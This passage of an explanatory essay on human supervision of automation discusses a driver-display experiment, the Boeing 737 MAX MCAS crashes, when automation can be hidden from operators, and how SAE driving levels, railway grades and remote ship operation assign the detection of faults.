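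Four groups of drivers saw different projections on the road ahead. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw its planned path in green, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. During a failure, the box around the pedestrian was missing or the green path ran straight through the pedestrian. With either display, a driver who could see the pedestrian could also see that the car had not responded.

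Drivers took over in about 85% of the recorded failures. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Daylight and visibility mattered far more. In Wang and colleagues' model, the odds of taking over were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and about nine times as high for hazards in plain view as for hazards that were hidden at first. (Their summary covers 218 failures, although 48 drivers with six each would make 288.)

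Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect. In this analysis, drivers with any of the three displays rated their situation awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the displays improved awareness, which in turn improved the response. But the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had gone. Drivers who had just braked in time may have felt that they had been well aware of the situation, so success could have raised the ratings instead.

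The effect on trust is more worrying. Compared with drivers who had no display, those who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher after events in which the car had failed, and those who saw the path and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher (answers ranged from 0 to 91). The path may have made clear what the car was going to do, but a driver who sees that the car is about to hit a pedestrian has no good reason to trust it more. The boxes alone raised awareness the most and did not significantly raise trust, so they are the most promising display for a supervisor.

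The night-time results are hard to interpret because the discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect", with higher awareness in the dark, but the results show lower awareness at night. The experiment also can't show how drivers respond to rare failures, because the participants had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, whereas a real driver might go months without one.

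### When the display repeats the mistake

Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 2 metres, which is also the set-point. The controller detects no error and keeps the pump at 10 litres a minute. The plant then starts drawing 12 litres a minute. If the tank's floor covers one square metre, the water level falls 12 centimetres an hour, but the display still shows 2 metres and a normal pump speed. If the operator asks for an explanation, the display can correctly show that the controller has not changed the pump speed because the sensor reading matches the set-point.

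More detail about the controller's reasoning won't help the operator notice the fault, because every step follows correctly from the false reading. The display shows that reasoning accurately but misreports the state of the tank, because it relies on the same sensor as the controller. This shared-sensor problem also affected the *Royal Majesty*, whose chart and autopilot relied on the same wrong position. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a bad sensor reading led automation to act dangerously.

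The value of a second reading depends on whether it would look different if there were a fault:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds beforehand × P(reading if there is a fault) / P(reading if there is none)

If the display shows 2 metres whether or not the sensor has stuck, the reading can't help the operator detect the fault. A glass gauge on the side of the tank can help, because it will usually disagree with a stuck sensor. Suppose the sensor is stuck on one day in a thousand, and the gauge disagrees with it on 95% of those days and on 1% of the others. A disagreement then raises the chance that the sensor has stuck from 0.1% to about 9%, which is high enough to justify checking the tank.

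Independent evidence can come from something other than a duplicate of the sensor. A meter on the outlet pipe would also reveal the problem if it showed 12 litres a minute leaving while the pump supplied 10. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers could get this evidence by looking through the windscreen, and the missing box was useful only to those who could see the pedestrian for themselves. A pilot in cloud or an operator in a windowless control room depends much more on what the designer has provided.

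Separate wiring alone does not make a reading independent. Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire displays of the main process information directly and use the computer's displays for finer detail. Directly wired displays would keep working if the computer failed, but a dial connected to the stuck level sensor would still show 2 metres.

Operators also have to use the independent evidence. Anyone who compared the Recommender's scores with the map could see its mistakes, but people still accepted about a third of its wrong advice when it was highly reliable. Operators may pay even less attention to a glass gauge that nobody has needed for ten years. An alarm could compare the gauge with the sensor for them, though it would need its own independent check.

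## When is it safe to hide automation from its operator?

If people are bad at watching reliable automation, a designer could try to build a function that needs no watching and leave it off the display. Skraaning and colleagues accept this as a legitimate choice. They expect that displaying everything advanced automation does would almost certainly overload operators.

Suppose an aircraft has 60 automatic functions, each with its own indicator. A pilot who glanced at each indicator for half a second every minute would spend 30 seconds of that minute checking them. No pilot would keep this up, and some of the skipped glances would matter. If 55 of the functions never need the pilot's help, hiding their indicators leaves five, which take two and a half seconds a minute to check.

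### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control helps a driver whose car has started to skid. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and when the two differ, it brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line. Skraaning and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, credit it with saving thousands of lives a year worldwide. They see little technical reason to make its workings visible.

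The best reason to hide the automation is lack of time. A skid can develop faster than a driver can read a message, and the driver should steer towards the intended path whether or not the system is helping. A display would therefore take the driver's eyes off the road without giving them anything to act on.

The lives saved are evidence that the function works, but we can't conclude from them that hiding it helped, because a car with the same function and a detailed display might have saved as many people. Still, the record shows that drivers can benefit from automation without following what it does.

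Stability control also hides only the details of its operation from the driver. Most cars flash a dashboard symbol when it activates and keep the symbol lit if it has failed, and the owner's manual describes the system.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

A hidden function in the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of its design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and are harsh on Boeing, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and design records.

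In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines on the previous model cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to rise further. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

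MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the surface at the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. MCAS then trimmed the nose down, and trimmed it back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

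The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. If the sensor in use stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down.

The original MCAS design had more protection against this. It required a high G-force as well as a high angle of attack, so a bad angle reading alone should not have set it off in ordinary flight. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The delivered version could act on a high angle reading without a high G-force.

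### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In 2012 Boeing engineers drew up a cockpit light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing later dropped it and relied on the warning light for the existing Speed Trim function. In a 2014 email about whether to announce an MCAS failure, an employee asked, "what would the crew do?" That question is worth asking about any indicator. The crew might have had very little to do if MCAS had merely stopped working, but if it was pushing the nose down by mistake, they could use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

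Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers had approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company remove the system from the flight crew manual. He called it "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and wrote that it operated far outside normal flight conditions. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

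Boeing's chief executive later defended the omission by arguing that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. The company also pointed out that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. Skraaning and colleagues think designers may have worried about giving pilots too many indications, but found little documentary evidence of this.

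The risk of overloading pilots is a much weaker reason to leave automation out of a manual than out of a cockpit display, because a page that pilots read on the ground doesn't compete for their attention in flight. Explaining MCAS would not have taken long. Boeing described it in two slides of a 75-page presentation to Southwest Airlines in 2014.

### What the crews saw and did

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's.

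When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and this happened several times before they realised the aircraft was trimming itself. The House committee credits a third pilot, in the spare cockpit seat, with recognising the problem and telling them what to do. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned the motor off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

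The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts after landing, but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the cutout switches. If the crew had known about MCAS, they might have known to report those too.

On 29 October 2018 a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. They had the same false reading and warnings, and the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and later their speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down, the crew trimmed it up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again.

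The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so a pilot who knew how it worked would have had good reason to leave them extended. The crew retracted them, and MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

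Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to "cutout" and leave them there. It did not mention MCAS, which Boeing explained to airlines three days later.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker activated, and the crew saw conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a general warning called Master Caution. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain only partly reversed this, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose down even after he fully reversed the next movement.

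The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they then used them. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds after these, MCAS trimmed the nose down again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total for the two crashes to 346. (Skraaning and colleagues give 364, an error.)

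### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major hazard may make an aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. The classification determines what protection a system needs, and a "major" rating did not require a second angle-of-attack sensor.

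Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser wrongly, pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and correct the trim immediately. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and use the cutout switches. FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for pilots to recognise and respond to a runaway. An international panel of regulators later found no studies to support that guidance.

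NTSB investigators found that Boeing had checked its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The tests did not reproduce the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots had to respond only to the stabiliser, without a stick shaker or conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

Even in the simulator, pilots did not always respond quickly. In 2012 one Boeing test pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with a runaway in about four seconds during a demanding turn. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether pilots who were trained in MCAS or knew about it would respond quickly enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 that mentioned the slow response, but no sign that anyone had told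 the FAA.

MCAS also behaved differently from the fault that pilots had practised. It moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot had corrected the trim. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which also moves the stabiliser automatically but more slowly. Boeing had considered repeated activations and concluded that they were no worse than one. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations without a correction made the control column too heavy to move.

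The importance of the assumption is easy to see in a simplified calculation:

chance of losing the aircraft = chance of a false activation × chance that the crew does not recover

Suppose a false activation happens once in a million flights. If one crew in a thousand fails to recover, Boeing would expect to lose one aircraft in a billion flights. If one crew in three fails, it would expect to lose one in three million. Two of the three crews whose flights the NTSB examined lost their aircraft. Three cases are too few to estimate the failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with near-certain recovery. A crew's chance of recovering also depends on what it knows, so hiding MCAS could raise the risk even if the software worked as before.

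### Would transparency have prevented the crashes?

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a 2022 journal article, calls the crashes "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". Skraaning and colleagues believe insight into MCAS could have helped the pilots tremendously. Both crews lacked information they could have used, but that doesn't mean a better display would have saved both aircraft.

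The case is stronger for Lion Air. The crew had several minutes and kept correcting the trim, so a clear message that MCAS was acting on a suspect sensor, with a reminder of the cutout switches, would probably have helped. The previous day's flight supports this, because its crew had the same aircraft and the same fault, and survived after using the switches. But that crew did not know about MCAS either. They had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and may have done so only because a third pilot was there to help.

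The Ethiopian crew appear to have found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. An earlier warning might have led them to correct the trim fully before switching off the motor. Knowing about MCAS alone is less likely to have been enough, since the FAA and Boeing had already issued new instructions. The captain had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator, so practice might have helped more than another message.

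More indicators could also have added to the confusion. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the pilots faced several alarms at once. He noted that the board did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations, so the recommendations do not show whether a better crew would have coped. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers test their assumptions with all the likely alerts present, and to develop standards for displays that help crews identify the most urgent action. An "MCAS active" light would not help crews do that if it were just one more warning.

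The rejected 2012 light would probably have helped even less, since it was meant to show that MCAS had failed to activate. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors would have been more relevant because it would have pointed to the bad sensor, although the crew would still have had to work out what the sensor was making the aircraft do. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard, but a software error left it inoperative on more than 80% of the MAX fleet.

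Changes to MCAS itself would have helped more. If it had compared the two sensors and stopped when they disagreed, it would not have pushed the nose down on either flight. If it had made only one small movement per event, the pilots could probably have held the aircraft level without diagnosing the fault. Better maintenance might have prevented the Lion Air crash, but the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before take-off. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its excessive authority therefore explain more of what the two crashes had in common than maintenance does. The crews needed transparency as a further protection because the design left them to deal with the fault.

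### Four conditions for hiding automation

Skraaning and colleagues regard the 737 MAX as a warning and not as proof that designers should never hide automation. They ask whether a hidden MCAS might have been safe with several sensors, better maintenance and a clearer cockpit. The comparison with stability control suggests four conditions for hiding a function:

| Condition | Stability control in cars | MCAS as delivered |
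|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | Compares steering, wheel speeds and the car's rotation | Failed: used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time |
| Limited authority | Brakes individual wheels briefly; the driver still steers | Failed: moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly |
| Safe response to its own failure | Switches off when it detects a fault and lights a symbol | Failed: kept acting on a false reading |
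| No reliance on the operator as backup | The driver doesn't have to diagnose a fault in the system | Failed: depended on pilots to recognise the fault and respond within seconds |

Independent inputs make a false activation less likely, and limited authority makes it less harmful. Neither is enough alone, because two sensors can fail for the same reason, and even a small movement can become dangerous if the automation keeps repeating it.

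An automated function can safely respond to a fault by switching itself off only if the operator can manage without it. A car without stability control still has its steering and ordinary brakes, but the driver should know that the extra protection has gone. If MCAS had switched itself off, the aircraft would have handled less well near a stall, which most flights never approach. That would have been much safer than acting on a false reading, but the pilots should still have been warned.

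The last condition is the most important for deciding what to show. A designer who counts on the operator to handle a failure has to provide the information and practice needed to handle it. MCAS failed this condition most clearly, because Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to counter a function that the company had removed from their manual.

It is reasonable to make an exception when the operator's natural reaction is enough to stop the automation. Before the 737 MAX, Boeing had put a version of MCAS on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, made only one limited movement per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the control column. Pilots will probably pull back when the nose drops unexpectedly, even if they have never heard of MCAS. On the 737 MAX, they had to identify the problem and reach for separate switches.

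These conditions come from a few cases, and no experiment has established them as a general rule. A designer would still need to test a hidden function with ordinary operators, realistic faults and all the alarms those faults would cause, and repeat the tests after a major change. MCAS was described as a function that pilots would hardly ever encounter, which fitted the 0.6-degree version much better than the one Boeing approved on the day it asked to remove MCAS from the manual.

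## Who has to detect a fault at each level of automation?

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to notice a false MCAS activation but didn't tell them so. Designers are less likely to make this mistake if they divide the job of handling a fault into tasks and make someone responsible for each one. For most faults, a person or machine has to detect the fault, tell whoever needs to know, confirm that it is real, respond to it, and check afterwards that the means of detection still works.

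Any of these tasks can belong to the operator, the machine, a remote centre, maintenance staff or the manufacturer. The examples here are for a radar at the front of a car:

| Task | Operator | Machine | Remote centre | Maintenance staff | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices late braking | Compares radar with camera | Notices that one car in a fleet brakes late | Find a bent bracket at a service | Finds a pattern in warranty claims |
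| Announce | Tells the garage | Lights a warning | Calls the passengers | Tell the owner | Issues a recall |
| Confirm | Looks for snow on the sensor | Repeats a self-test | Checks the car's video | Measure the radar's range | Tests a returned part |
| Respond | Takes over | Slows down and stops | Takes the car out of service | Realign the radar | Changes the software |
| Check detection | Sees that the warning lamp lights at start-up | Feeds itself a test signal | Reviews faults that raised no alarm | Cover the radar and see whether the warning appears | Studies crashes that followed an undetected fault |

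A crew can do one task well and fail to do the next. For example, the Lion Air pilots who flew the aircraft the day before the first crash detected the stabiliser's movements and responded to them, but did not report them to the people who could have fixed it.

Checking the detector is easy to neglect, because a dead detector and a healthy system both produce silence. If a detector fails silently at an average rate of λ times a year, and someone tests it every T years and repairs it at once, the share of the time it spends out of action is roughly

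λT / 2

A detector that fails once every ten years on average and is tested yearly is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.4%. If nobody tests it, it has about a 63% chance of failing within ten years.

### What the driving levels assign

The best-known scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually called J3016, whose current edition dates from April 2021. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who performs the fallback.

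At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. The driver does everything else and supervises the automation, which includes noticing when it does something wrong. The roles listed for the automation at these levels are doing its part of the driving and disengaging when the driver asks, and do not include detecting its own faults.

Many cars detect some faults themselves. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fails in a Level 1 car that keeps itself in its lane. The car displays a malfunction message and stops steering at the same moment, so the driver cannot rely on the message as an early warning and has to take over immediately.

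At Level 3 the car does all of the driving under the conditions it was designed for, such as slow traffic on a motorway. It also has to detect its own failures and ask the user to take over, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The user doesn't have to supervise the car, but must be "receptive", in the way that people can notice a fire alarm without watching it.

The user must also respond to evident failures elsewhere in the vehicle, even without a request to take over. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, the user should feel it and take over. If the glass falls out of a door mirror, SAE International does not expect the user to notice, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the car's driving.

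These two examples leave out faults that affect the driving but are hard to notice. SAE International describes a faulty brake that pulls a car slightly to the left. At Level 2, the driver notices the pull and corrects the steering or switches the automation off. At Level 4, the car detects the fault, corrects its course and continues in a restricted mode until it can stop safely. SAE gives no Level 3 version of the example, but a Level 3 car would probably steer against the pull, much as the tank controller pumped against the leak, and a user who was reading might feel nothing.

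At Level 4 the car performs the fallback itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights. Level 5 is the same except that the car can drive wherever a typical driver could. The people inside are passengers at both levels and don't have to respond to a failure. If a failure disables the automation completely, a separate function may stop the car in its lane, but SAE International treats that function as outside the levels.

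A Level 3 car may have a similar function that stops it if the user ignores a request to intervene, but Level 3 does not require it. The car must keep driving for at least "several seconds" after the request. That could be much too short, because drivers often take 27 seconds to recover from another task.

The levels describe the roles that the manufacturer expects people and machines to play. In SAE International's example, a driver who fails to watch the road still has the role of driver. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", the person expected to perform the fallback. A car's level therefore doesn't show whether anyone is awake to do so.

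### One faulty radar at every level

Suppose a car's forward radar normally detects vehicles up to 150 metres away, but a knock in a car park has tilted it and cut its range to 60 metres. The car is travelling at 108 km/h, 45 metres behind another car. The radar still detects that car, so nothing seems wrong. Then the car in front changes lane, and there is a stationary queue 100 metres ahead.

If the automation relies on the radar alone, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 79 metres to stop. With a healthy radar, it stops about 20 metres short of the queue. With the tilted radar, the automation starts to react 60 metres from the queue, and the vehicle hits it at about 59 km/h.

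Under J3016, the tasks for this fault fall as follows:

| Level | Who detects | Who is told | Who acts | If the car does not detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with radar used only for emergency braking | Not assigned, because emergency braking is outside the levels | Not assigned | Driver, who is already driving | **Nobody clearly assigned** to find the fault |
| 1 and 2 | Driver, by supervising; the car may also detect it | Driver, if the car detects it | Driver, at once | Driver must notice the wrong behaviour; **nobody clearly assigned** to work out that the radar is faulty |
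| 3 | Car | User, by a request to intervene | User | **Nobody clearly assigned**, unless the failure becomes evident to the user |
| 4 and 5, private car | Car | Nobody needs to be told for the car to stop safely | Car | **Nobody clearly assigned** during the trip; the owner or driver checks readiness beforehand |
| 4 and 5, fleet car | Car | Fleet staff, if the operator has arranged it | Car, then fleet staff for repairs | **Nobody clearly assigned** during the trip; fleet staff check readiness beforehand |

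A Level 2 driver who is watching the road may see the queue and brake in time without realising that the radar is faulty. Level 2 automation also has ordinary limitations, and SAE International does not count a brief lapse caused by one as a system failure. A driver who thinks the car is just bad at spotting stationary traffic has no reason to take it to a garage, so the fault will still be there when someone less attentive borrows the car.

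The gap at Level 3 is easier to overlook because there is a person in the driver's seat. That person is a backup for faults that trigger a warning or that anyone would feel. The tilted radar is not one of these faults, and the first evident sign of it may be the queue itself. A safety assessment should not count the user as a second detector for this fault, because the user is allowed to look away from the road.

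At Levels 4 and 5, the passengers are clearly not the backup. Someone still has to check before the trip that the car is ready. An owner cannot judge a radar's range by looking at the bumper, but a fleet can measure it in a workshop. SAE International lists readiness checks and repairs among the functions of fleet operations but does not specify how often staff should test each sensor.

J3016 classifies automation and imposes no requirements, so this is not really a defect. But it would be a mistake to use J3016 as a complete plan for dealing with faults.

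The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends displays that make clear whether the automation can work reliably in current and upcoming conditions. Such a display would help with the tilted radar only if the car had already detected the fault.

### Railways

Urban railways use grades of automation (GoA) that depend largely on which staff are on the train:

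| Grade | Who runs the train | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | A driver, with automatic protection against some errors | Driver |
| GoA 2 | The train starts, runs and stops automatically between stations | Driver in the cab, who watches the track and handles disruptions |
| GoA 3 | The train runs without a driver in the cab | Attendant, who can take over if necessary |
| GoA 4 | The train runs automatically | None needed |

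London's Victoria line is GoA 2, the Docklands Light Railway is GoA 3 and the Copenhagen Metro is GoA 4. As the grade rises, control centre staff and technicians do more of the work of confirming and responding to faults. If a door sensor fails on a GoA 4 train, the train can wait at the platform while controllers check the cameras and send someone to repair it.

Falling back safely is harder for a car because it may have to stop among other traffic. SAE International makes a similar comparison with airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks with few obstacles. A Level 3 car on an open road may need much more capable technology than such a shuttle, despite its lower level.

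Railways also depend heavily on detectors outside the train. In June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit a stationary train that the track circuits had failed to detect. The operator in the cab applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died. Federal investigators found that the transit authority had developed a better test for the circuits after near-collisions in 2005 but had not made sure staff used it across the network. The train's grade of automation did not show whether anyone was doing that test.

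### Ships with operators on shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has four degrees of ship automation. The first covers crewed ships with automated decision support, the second remotely controlled ships with a crew on board, the third remotely controlled ships without a crew, and the fourth fully autonomous ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) reviews 100 studies of such ships and finds that even the fourth degree usually involves people on shore who monitor the ship and act as backup.

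These remote operators work in two modes. In remote supervision they monitor the ship and decide whether to step in, and in remote control they steer it themselves. Zhang and colleagues list five scenarios for handling a hazard, which work equally well for a fault such as a failing radar:

| Scenario | Who detects the problem | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ship's system | The system proposes a solution, the operator approves it, and the system carries it out |
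| 2 | The ship's system | The operator rejects the proposal and acts instead |
| 3 | The ship's system | The system has no proposal, so the operator has to act |
| 4 | Only the operator | The operator acts |
| 5 | Nobody | The hazard remains |

Zhang and colleagues count only scenarios 2, 3 and 4 as needing the remote centre to intervene. Scenario 1 also needs an operator to approve the plan, and a hurried operator may approve a bad one.

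Whether scenario 4 or 5 applies depends on how the centre uses its staff. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between operators who evaluate incoming information and decide whether to take over, and operators who wait on standby until the system sends a request for help. A centre with only standby operators cannot rely on scenario 4. If the ship's system misses a fault, the operators will never receive a request, and the case becomes scenario 5.

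Even an operator who is actively watching has less information than a crew on board, because the operator cannot feel the ship move and the video may arrive late or in poor quality. This would also be a problem for Level 3 cars with a remote user, which the 2021 edition of J3016 allows. The remote user has to be receptive to evident failures such as a burst tyre, so the car would need some way to convey what a person in the driver's seat would feel.

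In one concept in the review, a single operator supervises up to six ships on the open sea, with about ten minutes an hour for each. A silent fault that develops just after the operator has finished with a ship could go unnoticed for 50 minutes, during which the ship would cover 10 nautical miles at 12 knots. That delay might be acceptable for a slowly failing pump in an empty ocean, but not for a collision-avoidance sensor near a coast. Zhang and colleagues add that monitoring even one uncrewed ship is difficult with current interfaces.

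A fault can also cut the link between the ship and the remote centre, so that the ship cannot report the problem and the operator cannot respond. The ship therefore has to detect the loss of contact and carry out a fallback without help, however the work is divided in normal service.

### Do levels settle who is responsible?

In 2018 the engineer David Kaber reviewed the arguments for and against levels of automation. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one criticism he discussed was that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". The levels describe who performs a task, but someone else may be responsible for the result.

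SAE International accepts this limit, describing its own levels as technical, not legal. The objection is therefore correct, but it applies mainly to people who expect to determine responsibility from a level number. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) also argues that such scales largely described automation without explaining how or why to give a task to a person or a machine.

Kaber wanted to improve the levels, and in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) he called for descriptions of how people respond to each level, as a basis for more detailed frameworks. EE World reports that his version of Level 3 would involve the person more in monitoring the road and the system. In principle, the person could then also detect the tilted radar, but this would require people to keep watching for rare failures, which they do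 badly.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would fix the problems with defining levels of automation. They cited a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had begun with strict levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. A crew using only the automatic throttle has to watch for different faults from a crew using only the autopilot, even if both arrangements are classed as the same level.

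They also described a 2014 workshop on automated drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence. The airlines' experience is more persuasive because they had tried to use the levels in training and daily operations.

Other replies were less hostile. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan, who helped create the original ten-level scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected design to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

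Giving a task to one party and responsibility for it to another also creates work that the level of automation can hide. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as the requirement to carry out a task and responsibility as accountability for its outcome. When different parties hold these, the responsible one has to monitor the other and perhaps step in, as a Level 2 driver does whenever the car steers.

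One study simulated an air traffic controller and three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Eight groups of functions, such as speed control, could be assigned to the flight crews or the controller. Combining five ways of dividing authority with five ways of dividing responsibility gave 25 arrangements. The total demand on the crews and the controller depended more on who was responsible for the work than on who did it.

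This result is partly due to the simulation's design, which added a monitoring task whenever one agent had authority and another had responsibility. The simulated people also acted instantly and without mistakes. The simulation is still useful for finding moments when one person has too much to monitor, but it cannot show how well a real controller would cope.

*Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022), a guide by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) for decision-makers with little background in the subject, sets out nine principles. The sixth is to be as explicit as possible about authority, responsibility and control for each function, and about what responsibility means for everyone involved. This principle is more useful than a level of automation for assigning fault detection, because a single car has many functions and a single function can have many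 faults.

Two of the other principles are hard to satisfy together. CIEHF wants designers to accept that people will have to monitor the automation at some level, but also warns them not to assume that people can monitor effectively when they have little to do for long periods. One way to do both is to give people checks with a definite beginning and end. A technician who measures a radar's range once a year has a much more manageable job than a user who has to watch for faults in the radar throughout every journey. But the technician has to measure it properly, and according to the ninth principle, automation can require greater reliability from the people who inspect, calibrate, maintain and test it.

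### Assigning the job in practice

"Fault identification at every level" therefore has to start from a list of faults. For each fault that could cause serious harm, the designer should name who does each of the five tasks and who or what will find the fault if the first detector misses it. *Models for responsibility assignment* describes charts of who is responsible for what in a system. These charts can reveal duties that nobody has, duties given to the wrong party and people with too many duties.

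The designer then has to check that each party has evidence that would look different if the fault were present, enough time to use it, and the skill and authority to act. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, add that each party must be able to perform all its functions together, including coordinating with others. For example, a remote operator may easily handle one alarm that takes five minutes to confirm, but if six ships each produce three such alarms an hour, the operator has 90 minutes of work every hour.

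For the tilted radar in a Level 3 car, a reasonable assignment might be:

- **Detect:** the car compares the radar with a camera throughout each trip.
- **Announce:** the car alerts the user and sends a fault record to the garage.
- **Confirm:** a technician measures the radar's range with a target at a known distance.
- **Respond:** the user takes over, and the car slows down and stops if the user does not. The technician then realigns the radar.
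- **Check detection:** the technician simulates a loss of range and sees whether the warning appears. The manufacturer studies crashes and near misses for radar faults that the cars failed to detect.

The user can take over without waiting for the technician, because an unnecessary handover usually does less harm than driving on with a faulty radar. This reasoning wouldn't hold if handovers were themselves dangerous or if the alarm went off so often that users began to ignore it.

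When no one can detect a fault in time, the manufacturer has to make the fault less harmful or leave out the function. With the same reaction time and braking, a car with a radar range of 60 metres could stop for a stationary queue from about 90 km/h. Limiting the automation to that speed would protect the passengers from this fault even if nobody detected it, as long as the radar's range did not fall further.

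## How do machines detect their own faults, and what do they miss?

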